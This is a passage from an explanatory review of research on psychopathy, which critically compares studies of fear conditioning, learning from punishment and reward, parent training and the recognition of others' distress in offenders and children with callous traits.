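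The researchers attribute the weak early response mainly to the affective facet of the PCL-R, which covers shallow emotion and lack of empathy. That would support a theory of callousness, but their table lists the same correlation under the interpersonal facet, which covers charm, lying and manipulation. The correlation with the affective facet also lost significance when they controlled for the other facets. Both facets belong to Factor 1, so the result still suggests that a criminal record is not the whole explanation, but it does not show whether weak conditioning is associated with callousness or with the interpersonal traits.

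Research on young people hasn't settled this question. Centifanti and colleagues describe three studies in which children with manipulative or narcissistic traits had weaker skin responses to sounds or other events, most of them unpleasant, while callousness made no difference. These effects appeared in boys but not girls. In another study, of 56 juvenile offenders, callousness went with weaker anticipation, but only when the unpleasant event came without a warning signal. Narcissism went with stronger anticipation. If weak anticipation mainly accompanies manipulativeness, it does little to explain why some people don't mind hurting others.

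Veit's group also found, oddly, that men who scored higher on this facet sweated less at the danger cue but rated it more negatively. The researchers suggest that these men may have been imitating the reaction they thought was normal, or that they understood that the face signaled danger but did not react physically. Blair offered a similar explanation for patients who said that harmless rule-breaking was always wrong. Ratings from people who may want to make a good impression are weak evidence of what they feel.

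### The 2016 result

Schultz, Balderston and colleagues (2016), in *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, tested American prisoners in a mobile scanner at the prison. They compared 19 men who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R with 31 who scored 20 or less. The men saw two abstract patterns, and a shock to the ankle followed one of them. Conditioning lasted only five rounds. Throughout, the men used buttons to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they expected a shock.

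On average, the men put the marker 53 points higher for the dangerous pattern than for the safe one. They also sweated more in response to the dangerous pattern, and overall the men with psychopathy did not differ from the others in how much more they sweated. The left amygdala's response differed more between the two patterns in the men with psychopathy than in the others, the opposite of what both the low-fear hypothesis and Blair's model predict.

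The researchers also divided the men by anxiety. Psychologists often distinguish primary psychopathy, which involves little anxiety, from secondary psychopathy, which involves a lot and may develop after trauma. Ten of the men counted as primary and nine as secondary. The primary group sweated somewhat more at the dangerous pattern than the secondary group. Schultz and colleagues concluded that people with secondary psychopathy might account for the low fear found in earlier studies. But the difference in sweating was not statistically significant (p = 0.068), and the raised amygdala response appeared in both groups.

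The amygdala result is also hard to interpret because the comparison prisoners showed no significant difference in amygdala response between the two patterns, even though they had clearly learned which was dangerous. Healthy people commonly show an amygdala response in this situation, so the men with psychopathy may have had an ordinary response that looked large beside an unusually weak one. That would still be evidence against the idea that their amygdala fails to respond to danger, but "enhanced" might be the wrong word for their response. The groups were also small for a brain-imaging study.

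### Why the results might differ

The three experiments with the most detailed published methods differ in almost every part of the design.

| | Rothemund and colleagues | Veit and colleagues | Schultz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy group | 11 offenders on bail or parole | 14 men in secure hospitals | 19 prisoners |
| PCL-R scores | 15 to 31 | 25 to 34 | 30 or more |
| Comparison group | 11 healthy men from the public | None | 31 prisoners scoring 20 or less |
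| Times danger cue appeared | 48 | 32 | 5 |
| Shock after danger cue | Always | Half the time | Always |
| Skin conductance in psychopathy group | Low to both cues | No difference between cues | Higher for danger cue |

Schultz and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers used cut-offs for psychopathy that were too low. This is not very convincing by itself, because adding men with milder traits to the psychopathy group should normally shrink any difference from the comparison group. In Veit's sample, the highest scorers also responded least. A lower cut-off could produce a false deficit only if it let in people who condition badly for some other reason.

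The choice of comparison group is a bigger problem. Flor, Birbaumer and Rothemund all compared offenders with healthy men from outside prison. Besides differing in psychopathy, the offenders may have used more drugs, had more head injuries or lived under more stress, any of which might weaken conditioning. Rothemund and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of drug or alcohol dependence, which removes one of these explanations from their study but not the rest. Schultz's comparison prisoners had much more in common with the psychopathy group, but their own amygdala response was weak, possibly because of imprisonment or the life that led to it.

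Anxiety could also matter, though the evidence is mixed. If Schultz's explanation is right and secondary psychopathy caused the earlier results, the men who conditioned poorly should have been the anxious ones. But Rothemund's offenders had about as much trait anxiety as the healthy men and still showed no startle effect. In Lykken's original study, the men who conditioned poorly fit Cleckley's description and reported little anxiety.

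A short experiment should make most learning problems easier to see, so Schultz's use of only five shocks is unlikely to explain why it found no deficit. With the numbers used earlier for the learning formula, five shocks would take the ordinary learner's value to about −6.7, the muted learner's to −3.4 and the slow learner's to −2.3. After 48 shocks, the slow learner would have nearly caught up. A muted learner should therefore have stood out in both experiments. A slow learner should have stood out in Schultz's and been hard to detect in Rothemund's, but Rothemund found a deficit and Schultz did not.

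Some psychologists instead attribute the problem to attention rather than fear, and expect people with psychopathy to react normally to a threat when it is their main focus. Schultz's prisoners continually estimated the chance of a shock while looking at patterns in the center of the screen, which kept their attention on the threat. Rothemund's and Veit's participants also had only the faces to look at, but they rated the likelihood of a shock only from time to time, so they had less reason to concentrate on the threat at every moment. That may be enough to explain the difference in results, though nobody has tested both versions on the same prisoners.

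The evidence for weak conditioning in psychopathy is therefore fairly strong when offenders with high scores are compared with healthy men outside prison, but much weaker when they are compared with other prisoners.

### Detecting a threat and feeling afraid

*Parsing Fear* (Hoppenbrouwers, Bulten and Brazil, 2016) argues that psychologists had used the word "fear" for two things: the automatic detection of a threat, along with the body's response to it, and the conscious experience of being afraid. When a truck swerves toward a driver, for example, she brakes and her heart pounds a second or two before she notices that she is frightened. The researchers combined the results of studies of psychopathy and found evidence that people with psychopathy are worse at detecting and responding to threats, but far less convincing evidence that they feel less fear.

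Most conditioning experiments measure only the automatic part of a fear response. Lykken's conclusion that sociopaths have little fear depended partly on how much they sweated, which doesn't show what they felt. Schultz's result is ambiguous for the same reason. An active amygdala shows that the brain has registered something important, but a man could have that response and feel excited rather than afraid.

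Centifanti and colleagues tested how 75 pupils responded to an unlearned threat. The pupils, mostly boys, were aged 11 to 16 and attended schools in England for children with emotional and behavioral difficulties. They wore virtual reality headsets and rode a simulated rollercoaster, and the researchers measured their skin conductance just after the ride reached the top of the first drop. Almost all the pupils responded. The strength of their response was almost unrelated to their teachers' ratings of their psychopathic traits, with a correlation of −0.02 for the total score and −0.13 for callousness.

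The result became more complicated when the researchers included anxiety, which only 59 pupils had reported. Less anxious pupils were more callous, but only if their skin responded weakly to the drop. The researchers had expected pupils with both low anxiety and a weak response to have the most psychopathic traits, and the result for callousness roughly fit this. But pupils typically said they had enjoyed the ride "quite a lot", so some of the skin response may have been excitement.

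Some psychologists think that people with psychopathic traits enjoy situations that frighten others, an idea called the fear enjoyment hypothesis. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* (Schneider, Hofmann and Mokros, 2025) tested it online with 211 adults from German-speaking countries, 69% of them women. The participants filled in questionnaires about their traits and then responded to pictures, such as a threatening animal or a pleasant scene. One key made the picture grow, as if they were walking toward it, and another made it shrink. In one block they had to approach pleasant pictures and retreat from frightening ones. In the other they did the reverse, and their responses took about 45 milliseconds longer on average.

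People who reported more Factor 1 traits were faster to approach frightening pictures. The correlation was −0.20, so the traits accounted for about 4% of the variation in speed. The researchers had also predicted that these people would be slower to retreat from them, but they weren't. Boldness, which sounds like the trait most relevant to enjoying danger, was unrelated to the main measure of approach and avoidance.

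Participants with more Factor 1 traits also rated frightening pictures less negatively (a correlation of 0.37). The average rating for these pictures was 1.78 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). Given the spread of the ratings, someone two standard deviations above average on these traits would be expected to give about 2.2, which is still very negative. Participants with more of these traits also tended to rate pleasant pictures less positively. Their ratings of both kinds of picture were closer to the middle of the scale, which fits a generally muted reaction at least as well as enjoyment of fear.

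The approach times are harder to explain this way, because after the researchers accounted for other traits, the effect appeared for frightening pictures but not for pleasant ones. However, the researchers didn't measure bodily responses, and few participants probably had traits as severe as those of the prisoners in conditioning studies. Researchers would need to record both sweating and reported feelings in the same experiment to find out whether men with psychopathy sweat less because they feel less fear, or sweat as much as other people but describe the feeling as fun.

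### Conditioning at age three and adult crime

Almost all these studies tested people after their problems had begun. A prisoner who conditions poorly may have done so since childhood, or years of drugs, violence and prison may have weakened his response. *Association of Poor Childhood Fear Conditioning and Adult Crime* (Yu Gao, Adrian Raine and colleagues, 2010) could examine whether poor conditioning came before crime because it used data on 1,795 children from Mauritius. At age three, the children heard one tone that came before an unpleasant noise and another that didn't, while researchers recorded their skin conductance.

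Twenty years later, the researchers searched for criminal records and found 137 offenders. They matched these offenders with 274 people from the same cohort who had no record but were similar in sex, ethnicity and early social disadvantage. At age three, the comparison children had sweated more at the warning tone than at the harmless one, but the future offenders, as a group, had not. Adult drug use and imprisonment cannot explain a difference that existed at three, so at least some of the poor conditioning found in offenders probably comes before their crimes.

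Poor conditioning may not have caused the crimes. A restless three-year-old who ignores the tones would also seem to condition poorly, and might get into trouble later because he is impulsive. The study is also much weaker evidence about psychopathy than about crime. Criminal records don't show whether someone feels guilt or cares about other people, and many offenders steal because they need money or fight because they lose their temper. A better test of the learning theory would rate the same adults for remorse and empathy, and check whether weak conditioning at age three predicts callousness in those who have never broken the law.

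## Learning from punishment and reward

In fear conditioning, the shock comes whatever the person does. Outside the laboratory, people's own actions often lead to punishment, and they have to learn which ones. Psychologists have tested this kind of learning in offenders since the 1950s, using electric shocks or the loss of money or points as punishment. In many of these experiments, offenders with psychopathy make more of the punished responses than other people. The reason is hard to establish because most of the tasks also offer rewards, so an offender who keeps making a punished response may be learning too little from the punishment or may want the reward too much.

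### Learning when not to press

Lykken's 1957 study also included a maze with 20 steps. At each step the person chose one of four levers. One was correct, and one of the three wrong levers gave a shock. The people who best fit Cleckley's description learned the correct route about as well as the others, but they were worse at avoiding the levers that gave shocks. So they had no general trouble with learning, but they learned less from the shocks than other people did.

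In 1970 another American psychologist, Frank Schmauk, found that offenders with psychopathy were worse than other people at avoiding mistakes that led to a shock, but not mistakes that cost them money. Perhaps the offenders cared about money but not much about shocks. Joseph Newman, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, suspected that it also mattered whether they had a chance to win something.

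Newman and Kosson (1986), in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, tested this with 60 white male prisoners. The men had to learn when to press a button and when not to. In one version, correct presses won money and wrong presses lost it. In the other, the men could only lose money, either by pressing when they shouldn't or by not pressing when they should. Men with psychopathy pressed wrongly more often than the other prisoners in the first version, but did just as well in the second.

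This result is hard to explain with either the low-fear hypothesis or Blair's model. If a wrong press costs 10 cents in both versions, and a man with psychopathy registers it as a loss of 5, he should learn slowly in both. Newman proposes that the prospect of a prize holds these men's attention, so they notice their losses less. But the equal scores in the second version are weaker evidence than the difference in the first, because a study of 60 men could easily miss a moderate difference.

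Blair, Mitchell and colleagues (2004), in *Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy*, varied the size of the gains and losses. Eight numbers appeared on a screen. Pressing a button won 2,000, 1,400, 700 or 1 point for four of the numbers and lost the same amounts for the other four. Pressing for a losing number is a commission error, and failing to press for a winning one is an omission error. Researchers need to count both to distinguish someone who presses for every number, and so makes only commission errors, from someone who presses at random and makes both kinds.

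The 19 men with psychopathy made more commission errors than the 21 comparison men. The size of the prize affected how both groups responded, but the size of the loss affected only the comparison group. Men with psychopathy pressed about as readily for a number that lost 2,000 points as for one that lost a single point. A muted learner, who feels every loss at half its value, would still treat those two numbers very differently. The result looks more like the vague knowledge of outcomes that Moul and colleagues propose, in which a man knows that a number is bad but not how bad. However, under their theory we would expect the same vagueness about prizes, and the men with psychopathy did respond to prize size.

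Later evidence does not support this conclusion about the size of losses. In the experiment with ten pictures worth different amounts, Blair and colleagues found that men with psychopathy chose the worse picture 16.8% of the time when the two values were close and 13.6% of the time when they were far apart. The comparison men's error rate fell by a similar amount, from 9.3% to 5.1%. These figures combine gains and losses, but the researchers found no sign that the pattern differed between the two.

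The picture experiment is also hard for Newman to explain, because the men with psychopathy made the most errors when both pictures lost points, and those trials had no reward to distract them. But they may have first learned the losing pictures' point values on other trials, when a winning picture on the screen could have distracted them.

### Playing on after the odds change

Newman also studied reward-dominant responding, in which people keep pursuing a reward while their losses mount. In *Response perseveration in psychopaths* (Newman, 1987), he and two colleagues tested prisoners with a computer card game. The men turned over one card at a time, winning or losing money on each, and could stop whenever they liked. The chance of winning started at 90% and fell by ten percentage points after every ten cards, until every card lost. If each win or loss is worth one chip, a player can expect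 to be 20 chips ahead after 50 cards, back where he started after 90, and 10 chips down after 100.

The men with psychopathy played more cards than the other prisoners and lost more money. The difference disappeared when the men saw a running record of their results and had to wait five seconds before each new card. If they barely minded losing money, the wait should have helped little, so they probably could learn from their losses but were playing too fast to do so. Proneness to boredom is also one of the PCL-R items, so some men may have quit sooner because the wait made the game duller.

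Newman and his colleagues explained such results with a four-stage theory, which Arnett and Smith (1992) describe in *Autonomic responsivity during passive avoidance in incarcerated psychopaths*. First, the chance of a reward commits a person to a course of action that is hard to interrupt. Second, an unexpected loss arouses the person, whether or not they have psychopathy. Third, most people pause to work out what went wrong, but people with psychopathy tend to carry on, often faster than before. Fourth, because they don't pause, they fail to connect the loss with what they did.

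If losses make men with psychopathy try harder, their hearts should beat faster after a loss. Arnett and Smith tested this in prisoners during a passive avoidance task. The men with psychopathy had lower heart rates after punishment, which fits a weak reaction to loss better than increased effort. In the first of two further experiments, Arnett and Smith (1997) found heart rates and response speeds consistent with either an unusually strong drive toward reward or a failure to shift attention, but only in men with low anxiety. The second experiment did not clearly support any of the theories.

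Smith, Arnett and Newman (1992) cite other experiments that divided offenders by their scores on an anxiety questionnaire. The problem with passive avoidance appeared in men with little anxiety, which agrees with Lykken's description of people who are hard to frighten. A study with many anxious men in its psychopathy group might therefore find no deficit.

### When the rewarded choice changes

In the card game, the odds got worse gradually and the only alternative was to quit. In reversal learning, one choice is always better, but which one it is changes, and the person has to notice the change. Blair and his colleague Salima Budhani tested this with pairs of pictures. In some pairs the right picture always won, but in others it won only 80% of the time, so a player who lost once couldn't tell whether the right picture had changed.

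A 2005 study found that children with psychopathic tendencies had more trouble than other children after the correct choice switched, but only when the change was hard to detect. In a later study of adult offenders by the same researchers, men with psychopathy learned the original choices normally but made more errors than other offenders after the switch, whether the feedback was reliable or unreliable. Because they learned normally before the switch, inattention or lack of motivation is unlikely to explain their errors.

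People with psychopathy seem to notice a loss when it happens. In *Disrupted Reinforcement Signaling in the Orbitofrontal Cortex and Caudate*, Finger, Marsh and colleagues (2011) cite evidence that people with psychopathic traits change their response normally right after an error. They have difficulty gradually learning which choice is better and then using what they have learned. A player who switches after a loss but soon returns to his earlier choice would make many errors in a reversal task, even if every loss bothered him.

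Two brain-imaging studies with a similar task both indicate that the loss registers in some way. In 2008, Finger and colleagues scanned 14 children with psychopathic traits and disruptive behavior, 14 with ADHD and 14 healthy children. When a choice that used to win brought a loss, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex fell in the healthy children and in those with ADHD, but not in those with psychopathic traits. Many children with psychopathic traits also have ADHD, but ADHD apparently doesn't produce the same response. In 2015, Sarah Gregory and colleagues scanned violent men with antisocial personality disorder, some of whom also had psychopathy, along with healthy men. In the men with psychopathy, unexpected punishment didn't reduce activity in the posterior cingulate cortex and the insula, as it did in the others. Their response was unusually strong, whereas we would expect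 a weak one from a brain that was simply insensitive to punishment.

### Psychopathy or antisocial personality disorder

Most men with psychopathy also have antisocial personality disorder, so if they learn worse than law-abiding men, either condition could be the reason. In *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, De Brito, Viding and colleagues (2013) tried to separate the effects of the two. They tested 45 violent offenders on probation in England who all had antisocial personality disorder. Of these, 17 also met the study's criterion for psychopathy and 28 did not. The third group was 21 healthy men without criminal records. The three groups had similar ages and IQs.

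| Average | Healthy men | Offenders without psychopathy | Offenders with psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCL-R score | 3.8 | 16.7 | 28.3 |
| All errors in the reversal task | 9.6 | 15.7 | 14.1 |
| Errors after the switch, unreliable feedback | 4.3 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Seconds taken to choose a color in the betting task | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

In the reversal task, the offenders without psychopathy did worse than the healthy men. The offenders with psychopathy also tended to do worse, though not significantly, and the two groups of offenders did not differ. De Brito and colleagues also used Blair's task with eight numbers. Contrary to their prediction, the men with psychopathy did not make more commission errors than the other offenders. Both groups of offenders made slightly more than the healthy men, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). De Brito and colleagues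 write in their summary that the offenders "failed to learn from punishment cues", which is too strong for that result.

All three groups made about the same number of omission errors, and they made more of them as the task went on, while their commission errors fell. The men were therefore pressing less often for winning and losing numbers alike, so part of what looks like learning about the losing numbers may have been a growing reluctance to press at all. The size of the loss did not affect commission errors in any group, even the healthy men, so the most striking result from 2004 did not recur.

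The study also counts against haste as a general explanation. In one task, the men saw how many of ten boxes were red and how many were blue, guessed which color hid a token, and bet on their guess. The offenders took longer than the healthy men to choose a color, but they chose the less likely one more often when the odds were close. Newman's pause may therefore help only when a person has recent results to think over. The offenders also didn't bet significantly more than the healthy men, although we would expect them to if the chance of a big win excited them more.

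These findings may mean that poor learning from punishment is linked to a long history of antisocial behavior and does little to explain callousness. This would also explain the earlier results. The comparison prisoners in the 2006 picture experiment had an average PCL-R score of only 7.8, far below that of De Brito's offenders without psychopathy, so they probably had much less past antisocial behavior as well as fewer psychopathic traits. One result against this interpretation is that Factor 1 predicted errors in that experiment better than Factor 2 did. De Brito's samples were also too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two kinds of offender. But the men with psychopathy scored more than twice as high as the other offenders on the affective items of the PCL-R, with no visible difference in how well they learned.

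### A weak response to early wins and losses

In 2011, Finger and colleagues looked for the teaching signal by scanning 15 adolescents with conduct problems and psychopathic traits and 15 healthy adolescents as they learned which of eight pictures to press for. Pressing for four of the pictures won 100 points, and pressing for the other four lost 100. In the first block, participants couldn't yet know which pictures lost points, and both groups pressed for more than three of the four losing ones. In later blocks, the healthy group almost never pressed for a losing picture, while the other group still pressed for about one per block.

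The healthy adolescents had stronger responses than the others in the orbitofrontal cortex and the caudate, which is part of the striatum, but only in the first block, and regardless of whether they won or lost. According to the learning formula, prediction errors are largest in this block. A new picture has no value yet (V = 0), so the first prediction error equals r, whatever the learning rate. If activity in these regions tracks prediction errors, the other adolescents' weaker responses suggest weaker prediction error signals for both gains and losses, rather than a lower learning rate. That fits the general weakness Blair once proposed better than it fits low fear.

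But several regions involved in attention showed the same pattern, so the adolescents with psychopathic traits may have paid less attention when they first saw the pictures. Ten of the 15 also had ADHD, compared with none of the healthy group. The amygdala, the most important region in Blair's model, responded less in the psychopathic group throughout the task, but the difference covered too small an area to be significant after correction for testing the whole brain. The study compared them only with healthy adolescents, so it can't show whether callousness or conduct problems in general explain the weak signals.

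### Acting despite a bad sign

A signal of something unpleasant can make people hold back even when the signal is unrelated to what they are doing. A diner who smells sour milk, for example, may put down a forkful of good cake. Psychologists call this Pavlovian inhibition. It may normally help people avoid punishment, because a place or face they associate with trouble slows them down before they have thought about the consequences.

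Geurts, von Borries and colleagues (2022), in *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition*, tested this on 15 violent offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital and 18 of the hospital's male employees. The men first learned, by winning and losing money, which shapes on a screen to collect and which to avoid. Next they learned that one pattern with a sound often came before a bitter drink, another often came before a juice they liked, and a third never came before a drink. Finally, they did the shapes task again with one of these patterns in the background. The pattern was unrelated to which shapes paid, so ideally they would have ignored it.

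When the pattern for the bitter drink was in the background, the men as a whole collected fewer shapes and moved away from more of them. The offenders did this about as much as the employees. Among the offenders, though, this pattern held back men with higher PCL-R scores less. The pattern seemed to affect how much they did rather than which direction they chose, since the higher scorers also tended to be more active than the others when the task was to move away.

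These men had apparently noticed the warning, since higher scorers had stronger amygdala responses to the bad pattern while learning what the patterns meant. The offenders as a group also had stronger responses than the employees. Schultz and colleagues found something similar in their prisoners during fear conditioning. Amygdala activity did not predict how much the pattern later held a man back. So a person could learn that something is bad without that knowledge affecting his actions in the usual way. Blair's original model, which proposes a weak amygdala, doesn't describe this well.

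Fifteen men is a small sample for this conclusion. The employees' inhibition also varied about as widely as the offenders', although none of the employees had a criminal record. Weak Pavlovian inhibition is therefore not enough to make someone violent. Geurts and colleagues suggest that it might do so in combination with, for example, an unusually strong attraction to rewards.

### Do people with psychopathy want rewards more?

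The best-known evidence for a stronger attraction to reward is a 2010 study by Joshua Buckholtz and colleagues. They gave volunteers from the general public amphetamine, which releases dopamine in the brain, and separately scanned volunteers who were expecting to win money. In people with more impulsive and antisocial traits, the drug released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum that responds strongly to rewards. This area also responded more strongly in such people while they waited for the money. The finding concerned impulsiveness rather than callousness, and the volunteers' traits were much milder than those of prisoners with psychopathy.

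In 2017, Joshua Hosking and colleagues had prisoners choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, activity in the right nucleus accumbens tracked the value of the options more strongly in men with more psychopathic traits. The connection between this region and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was weaker in these men, and the weaker it was, the more convictions they had. A weak connection could make someone choose the smaller sum even if he wanted it no more than other people do, because his longer-term goals would have less influence on the choice.

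Other positive results depend on what the researchers compared. *Psychopathic traits modulate brain responses to drug cues in incarcerated offenders* cites a study by Pujara and colleagues in which, among men with PCL-R scores of 30 or more, higher scores went with a bigger difference between the striatum's responses to winning and to losing. Blair reports that in the same study, psychopathy was unrelated to the response to winning compared with neutral outcomes, and higher scores went with a weaker response to losing. The difference could therefore grow without a stronger response to winning. In another study, offenders with psychopathy had stronger responses while expecting a reward than the less impulsive half of the healthy comparison group, but not stronger than the more impulsive half.

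*Neuroimaging Metrics of Drug and Food Processing in Cocaine-Dependence* summarizes this evidence as showing that adults with psychopathic traits are consistently more sensitive to many kinds of reward. Blair (2019) concludes that the results for adults are mixed, which is more convincing because the positive results depend so much on which comparison is made.

Most results for adolescents go in the other direction, as Blair noted in the same review. *A neurocognitive model of early onset persistent and desistant antisocial behavior* (van de Groep, Bos and colleagues, 2023) describes a Dutch study of people first arrested as children. Those whose antisocial behavior had continued to age 17 had weaker striatal responses to reward and stronger amygdala responses to loss. We would expect the opposite if they craved rewards and were little affected by losses.

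It is much less clear that callousness explains these weak striatal responses. In the Dutch study, adolescents with more callous-unemotional traits had weaker responses to reward, but *Functional Connectivity of the Nucleus Accumbens across Variants of Callous-Unemotional Traits* lists several studies with conflicting results. In one sample of healthy adolescents, a link between these traits and the striatum's response to an expected reward disappeared once the researchers controlled for conduct problems. ADHD is another likely cause, since it is associated with weak responses to reward and more than 60% of the participants in many of the adolescent samples had it. If ADHD becomes less common or changes with age, that might explain why adults don't show the same pattern.

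Behavioral evidence gives little support to the idea of excessive desire either. *Inverted Social Reward* (Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues, 2014) found that adults with more psychopathic traits were no quicker to respond for money or social approval. They did report enjoying callous treatment of others more, which suggests that some of them differ in what they find rewarding. *Higher Trait Psychopathy Is Associated with Increased Risky Decision-Making* found that psychopathy scores were unrelated to risky choices in the first run of a gambling task. In the second run, participants made fewer risky choices on average, but those with higher scores made more than the rest (a correlation of 0.45). If the high scorers simply craved big wins, they should have taken more risks from the start. They seem instead to have learned less caution from the first run.

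### Time-out and praise at home

Programs for children with conduct problems usually begin by teaching parents to praise and reward good behavior. They then teach parents to punish misbehavior with time-out, in which the child spends a few minutes alone without toys or attention. If children with callous-unemotional traits learn poorly from punishment but normally from reward, they should improve during the reward part of the program and benefit less from time-out.

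In 2005 the Australian psychologists David Hawes and Mark Dadds reported on 56 boys aged four to eight whose parents took such a program. Boys with high callous-unemotional traits had worse conduct problems at the start and were more likely to still have a diagnosis six months after treatment. They responded to the reward-based part about as well as the other boys did, but time-out worked less well on them and seemed to upset them less. The researchers found no evidence that these boys' parents had used the methods less faithfully.

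This result matches the punishment theory better than most laboratory results do, and it concerns behavior that matters to families. But time-out works by taking away company and attention. A boy who cares little for either loses little by sitting alone, so a weak response to time-out could reflect a weak interest in other people rather than a weak response to punishment in general. Rewards also came first in the program, so parents had already dealt with whatever was easiest to change by the time they introduced time-out. A fair comparison would assign some families to start with rewards and others to start with discipline.

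Eva Kimonis and colleagues in Australia have since adapted an established program, parent-child interaction therapy, for young children with these traits. They coach parents to be warmer and teach the child to recognize and respond to other people's feelings. They also add tokens that the child can exchange for prizes, so that discipline relies less on time-out. In a first trial with about two dozen families, the children's conduct problems fell considerably, but there was no comparison group. A randomized trial with about 40 families then compared the adapted program with the standard one. Children improved in both. The main advantage of the adapted program appeared three months later, when children from the standard program had lost some of their gains in conduct and the others had mostly kept theirs.

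The trial suggests that callous children can learn from parents, but it can't show that the rewards were responsible, because the adapted program also added warmth and lessons about feelings. The standard program didn't fail either, even though it relies more on time-out, so these children's insensitivity to punishment seems to be only partial.

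## Responses to other people's distress

In most of the experiments described so far, participants received the shocks and losses themselves. Blair's model differs most from the low-fear hypothesis in predicting that people with psychopathy respond weakly to other people's distress. Psychologists have tested this by measuring sweat, asking people to name facial expressions and scanning brains. They have often found a weaker response, though the difference tends to be small and isn't always limited to distress. The theory is about whether another person's distress changes what someone does afterward, but psychologists have tested that much less often.

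### Crying children and attacking dogs

*The Psychopathic Individual* (Blair and colleagues, 1997) reports an experiment in which 18 prisoners with psychopathy and 18 other prisoners viewed slides. Some slides showed distress, such as a crying child, while others showed a threat, such as an attacking dog, or something neutral. The prisoners with psychopathy sweated less than the others in response to the distress slides, but the groups did not differ in their responses to the threatening or neutral ones.

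The low-fear hypothesis predicts nearly the opposite. A man with little fear should sweat less at the dog, and he has no obvious reason to sweat less at the child. Blair took the result as support for his first theory, the violence inhibition mechanism. But with 18 men in each group, he could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups' responses to threat.

Later results suggest that Blair did miss a weaker response to threat. In 1999 he tested children with psychopathic tendencies in a similar way, and they responded weakly to the threatening pictures as well as the distressing ones. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (2019) combines studies of male offenders and reports that men with higher Factor 1 scores tend to have weaker automatic responses to threat. Factor 2 scores were unrelated to these responses (a correlation of −0.005). Men with high Factor 1 scores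 are also the ones who should care least about a crying child, so these results fit Blair's later model better than his first.

The response to victims may still be the more unusual of the two. Gary Levenston, Christopher Patrick and colleagues (2000) gave prisoners the startle test while they looked at pictures. People blink harder at a sudden noise when they are afraid, and less hard when they are enjoying what they see. Prisoners without psychopathy blinked harder than usual during scenes of people being hurt, while those with psychopathy blinked less hard, as if the scenes interested them. The two groups differed more on these pictures than on any others.

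Researchers have also looked for weak responses in the face. When people see someone frown or smile, their facial muscles slightly mimic the expression within a second or so. In *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others*, Künecke, Mokros and colleagues (2018) placed electrodes over the muscle that pulls the eyebrows down. They tested 261 men, a large sample for this field, including offenders with high psychopathy scores, offenders with low scores and men who weren't offenders. Each man watched faces turn angry, happy or sad and named the emotion. The three groups' responses did not differ significantly for any emotion, although the researchers had expected, based on Blair's model, that the high-scoring offenders would respond more weakly to sad and happy faces.

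This is one of the better null results on distress, but it has gaps. The researchers left out fearful faces because no facial muscle responds to them reliably, and they had the men name every expression, which kept their attention on the emotion. By contrast, *Subnormal short‐latency facial mimicry responses to dynamic emotional facial expressions* (van Boxtel, Zaalberg and de Wied, 2021) found weak responses to moving faces in adolescent boys with disruptive behavior and callous-unemotional traits. Age could explain the difference, since adult offenders have had longer to learn how to look concerned, but deliberate acting is unlikely to explain much because the muscle responses in both studies were so fast.

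The evidence from heart rate is more positive. The heart normally slows for a moment when something catches a person's attention. In *Diagnosing callous-unemotional personality traits by heart rate orienting responses*, people who described themselves as more callous showed less slowing at pictures of distress and said the pictures affected them less. Only the less callous group responded more to pictures of distress than to neutral ones.

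### Recognizing fear and sadness

A child who mistakes a playmate's fear for surprise can't learn much from it. In *A selective impairment in the processing of sad and fearful expressions* (2001), Blair and his colleagues tested whether children with psychopathic tendencies have trouble recognizing emotions in faces. They showed children faces that changed gradually from a neutral look to a full expression. Children with psychopathic tendencies needed a stronger expression than other children did to recognize sadness, and they often mistook fear for another emotion even at full strength. They recognized happiness, surprise, disgust and anger about as well as other children.

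Other researchers have repeated this kind of test many times, and they disagree about whether psychopathy particularly affects the recognition of fear and sadness. Künecke and colleagues summarize three attempts to combine the results. In 2008 Abigail Marsh, an American psychologist, and Blair pooled 20 studies of antisocial people in general. They found that these people were worse at recognizing fear and sadness, especially fear. Fear is one of the harder expressions to name, but they concluded that this difficulty alone could not explain the result.

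Four years later, Dawel, O'Kearney and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Not just fear and sadness*. They combined 29 experiments on psychopathy, totaling 1,376 participants, and found problems recognizing several emotions in both faces and voices, including happiness and surprise in faces. In 2011, a team led by Kevin Wilson had found weak deficits for fear, sadness and happiness.

The two sides studied somewhat different people. Marsh and Blair included anyone with a history of antisocial behavior, and they found no difference between antisocial people with and without psychopathy. Their fear result may therefore reflect antisocial behavior more than callousness. Dawel's result is more relevant to psychopathy and partly fits Blair's model. Blair counts happy faces as rewards, so his model allows that people with psychopathy might read them poorly too, but it doesn't explain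 difficulty with surprised faces, which are neither rewards nor punishments.

The difficulty with recognizing emotions in faces is small in adults. *The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* (2025) combines 13 studies and gives the average difference between people with high and low psychopathic traits as 0.24 standard deviations. An average person in the high group would do worse than about 59% of the low group, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure covers six emotions together, so it doesn't show whether fear is affected differently from the others. Eight of the 13 studies gave no information about participants' other psychiatric problems, which could explain part of the difference.

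Results vary widely around that average. In one study, offenders with high scores named half the faces correctly, while those with low scores named 71%. In another, Newman and a colleague compared 50 prisoners who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R with 61 who scored 20 or less and found no difference. Many people with severe psychopathy can evidently recognize a frightened face, so if they still don't mind frightening people, poor recognition can't be the whole reason.

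### Attention to the eyes

The psychologist Mark Dadds suspected that callous children misread fear because they don't look enough at the eyes, which widen in fear and most clearly distinguish a frightened face. In 2006 he and his colleagues asked boys to name the emotions in pictures of faces. Boys with more callous-unemotional traits were worse at recognizing fear when they could look wherever they liked, but the difference disappeared when the researchers told them to look at the eyes. Earlier researchers had found that the same instruction helped a woman with amygdala damage recognize fear.

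He then tracked the eye movements of about a hundred boys. The more callous boys looked at the eyes less often and for less time, and were less likely to look there first. Among the more callous boys, those who looked at the eyes first were better at recognizing fear.

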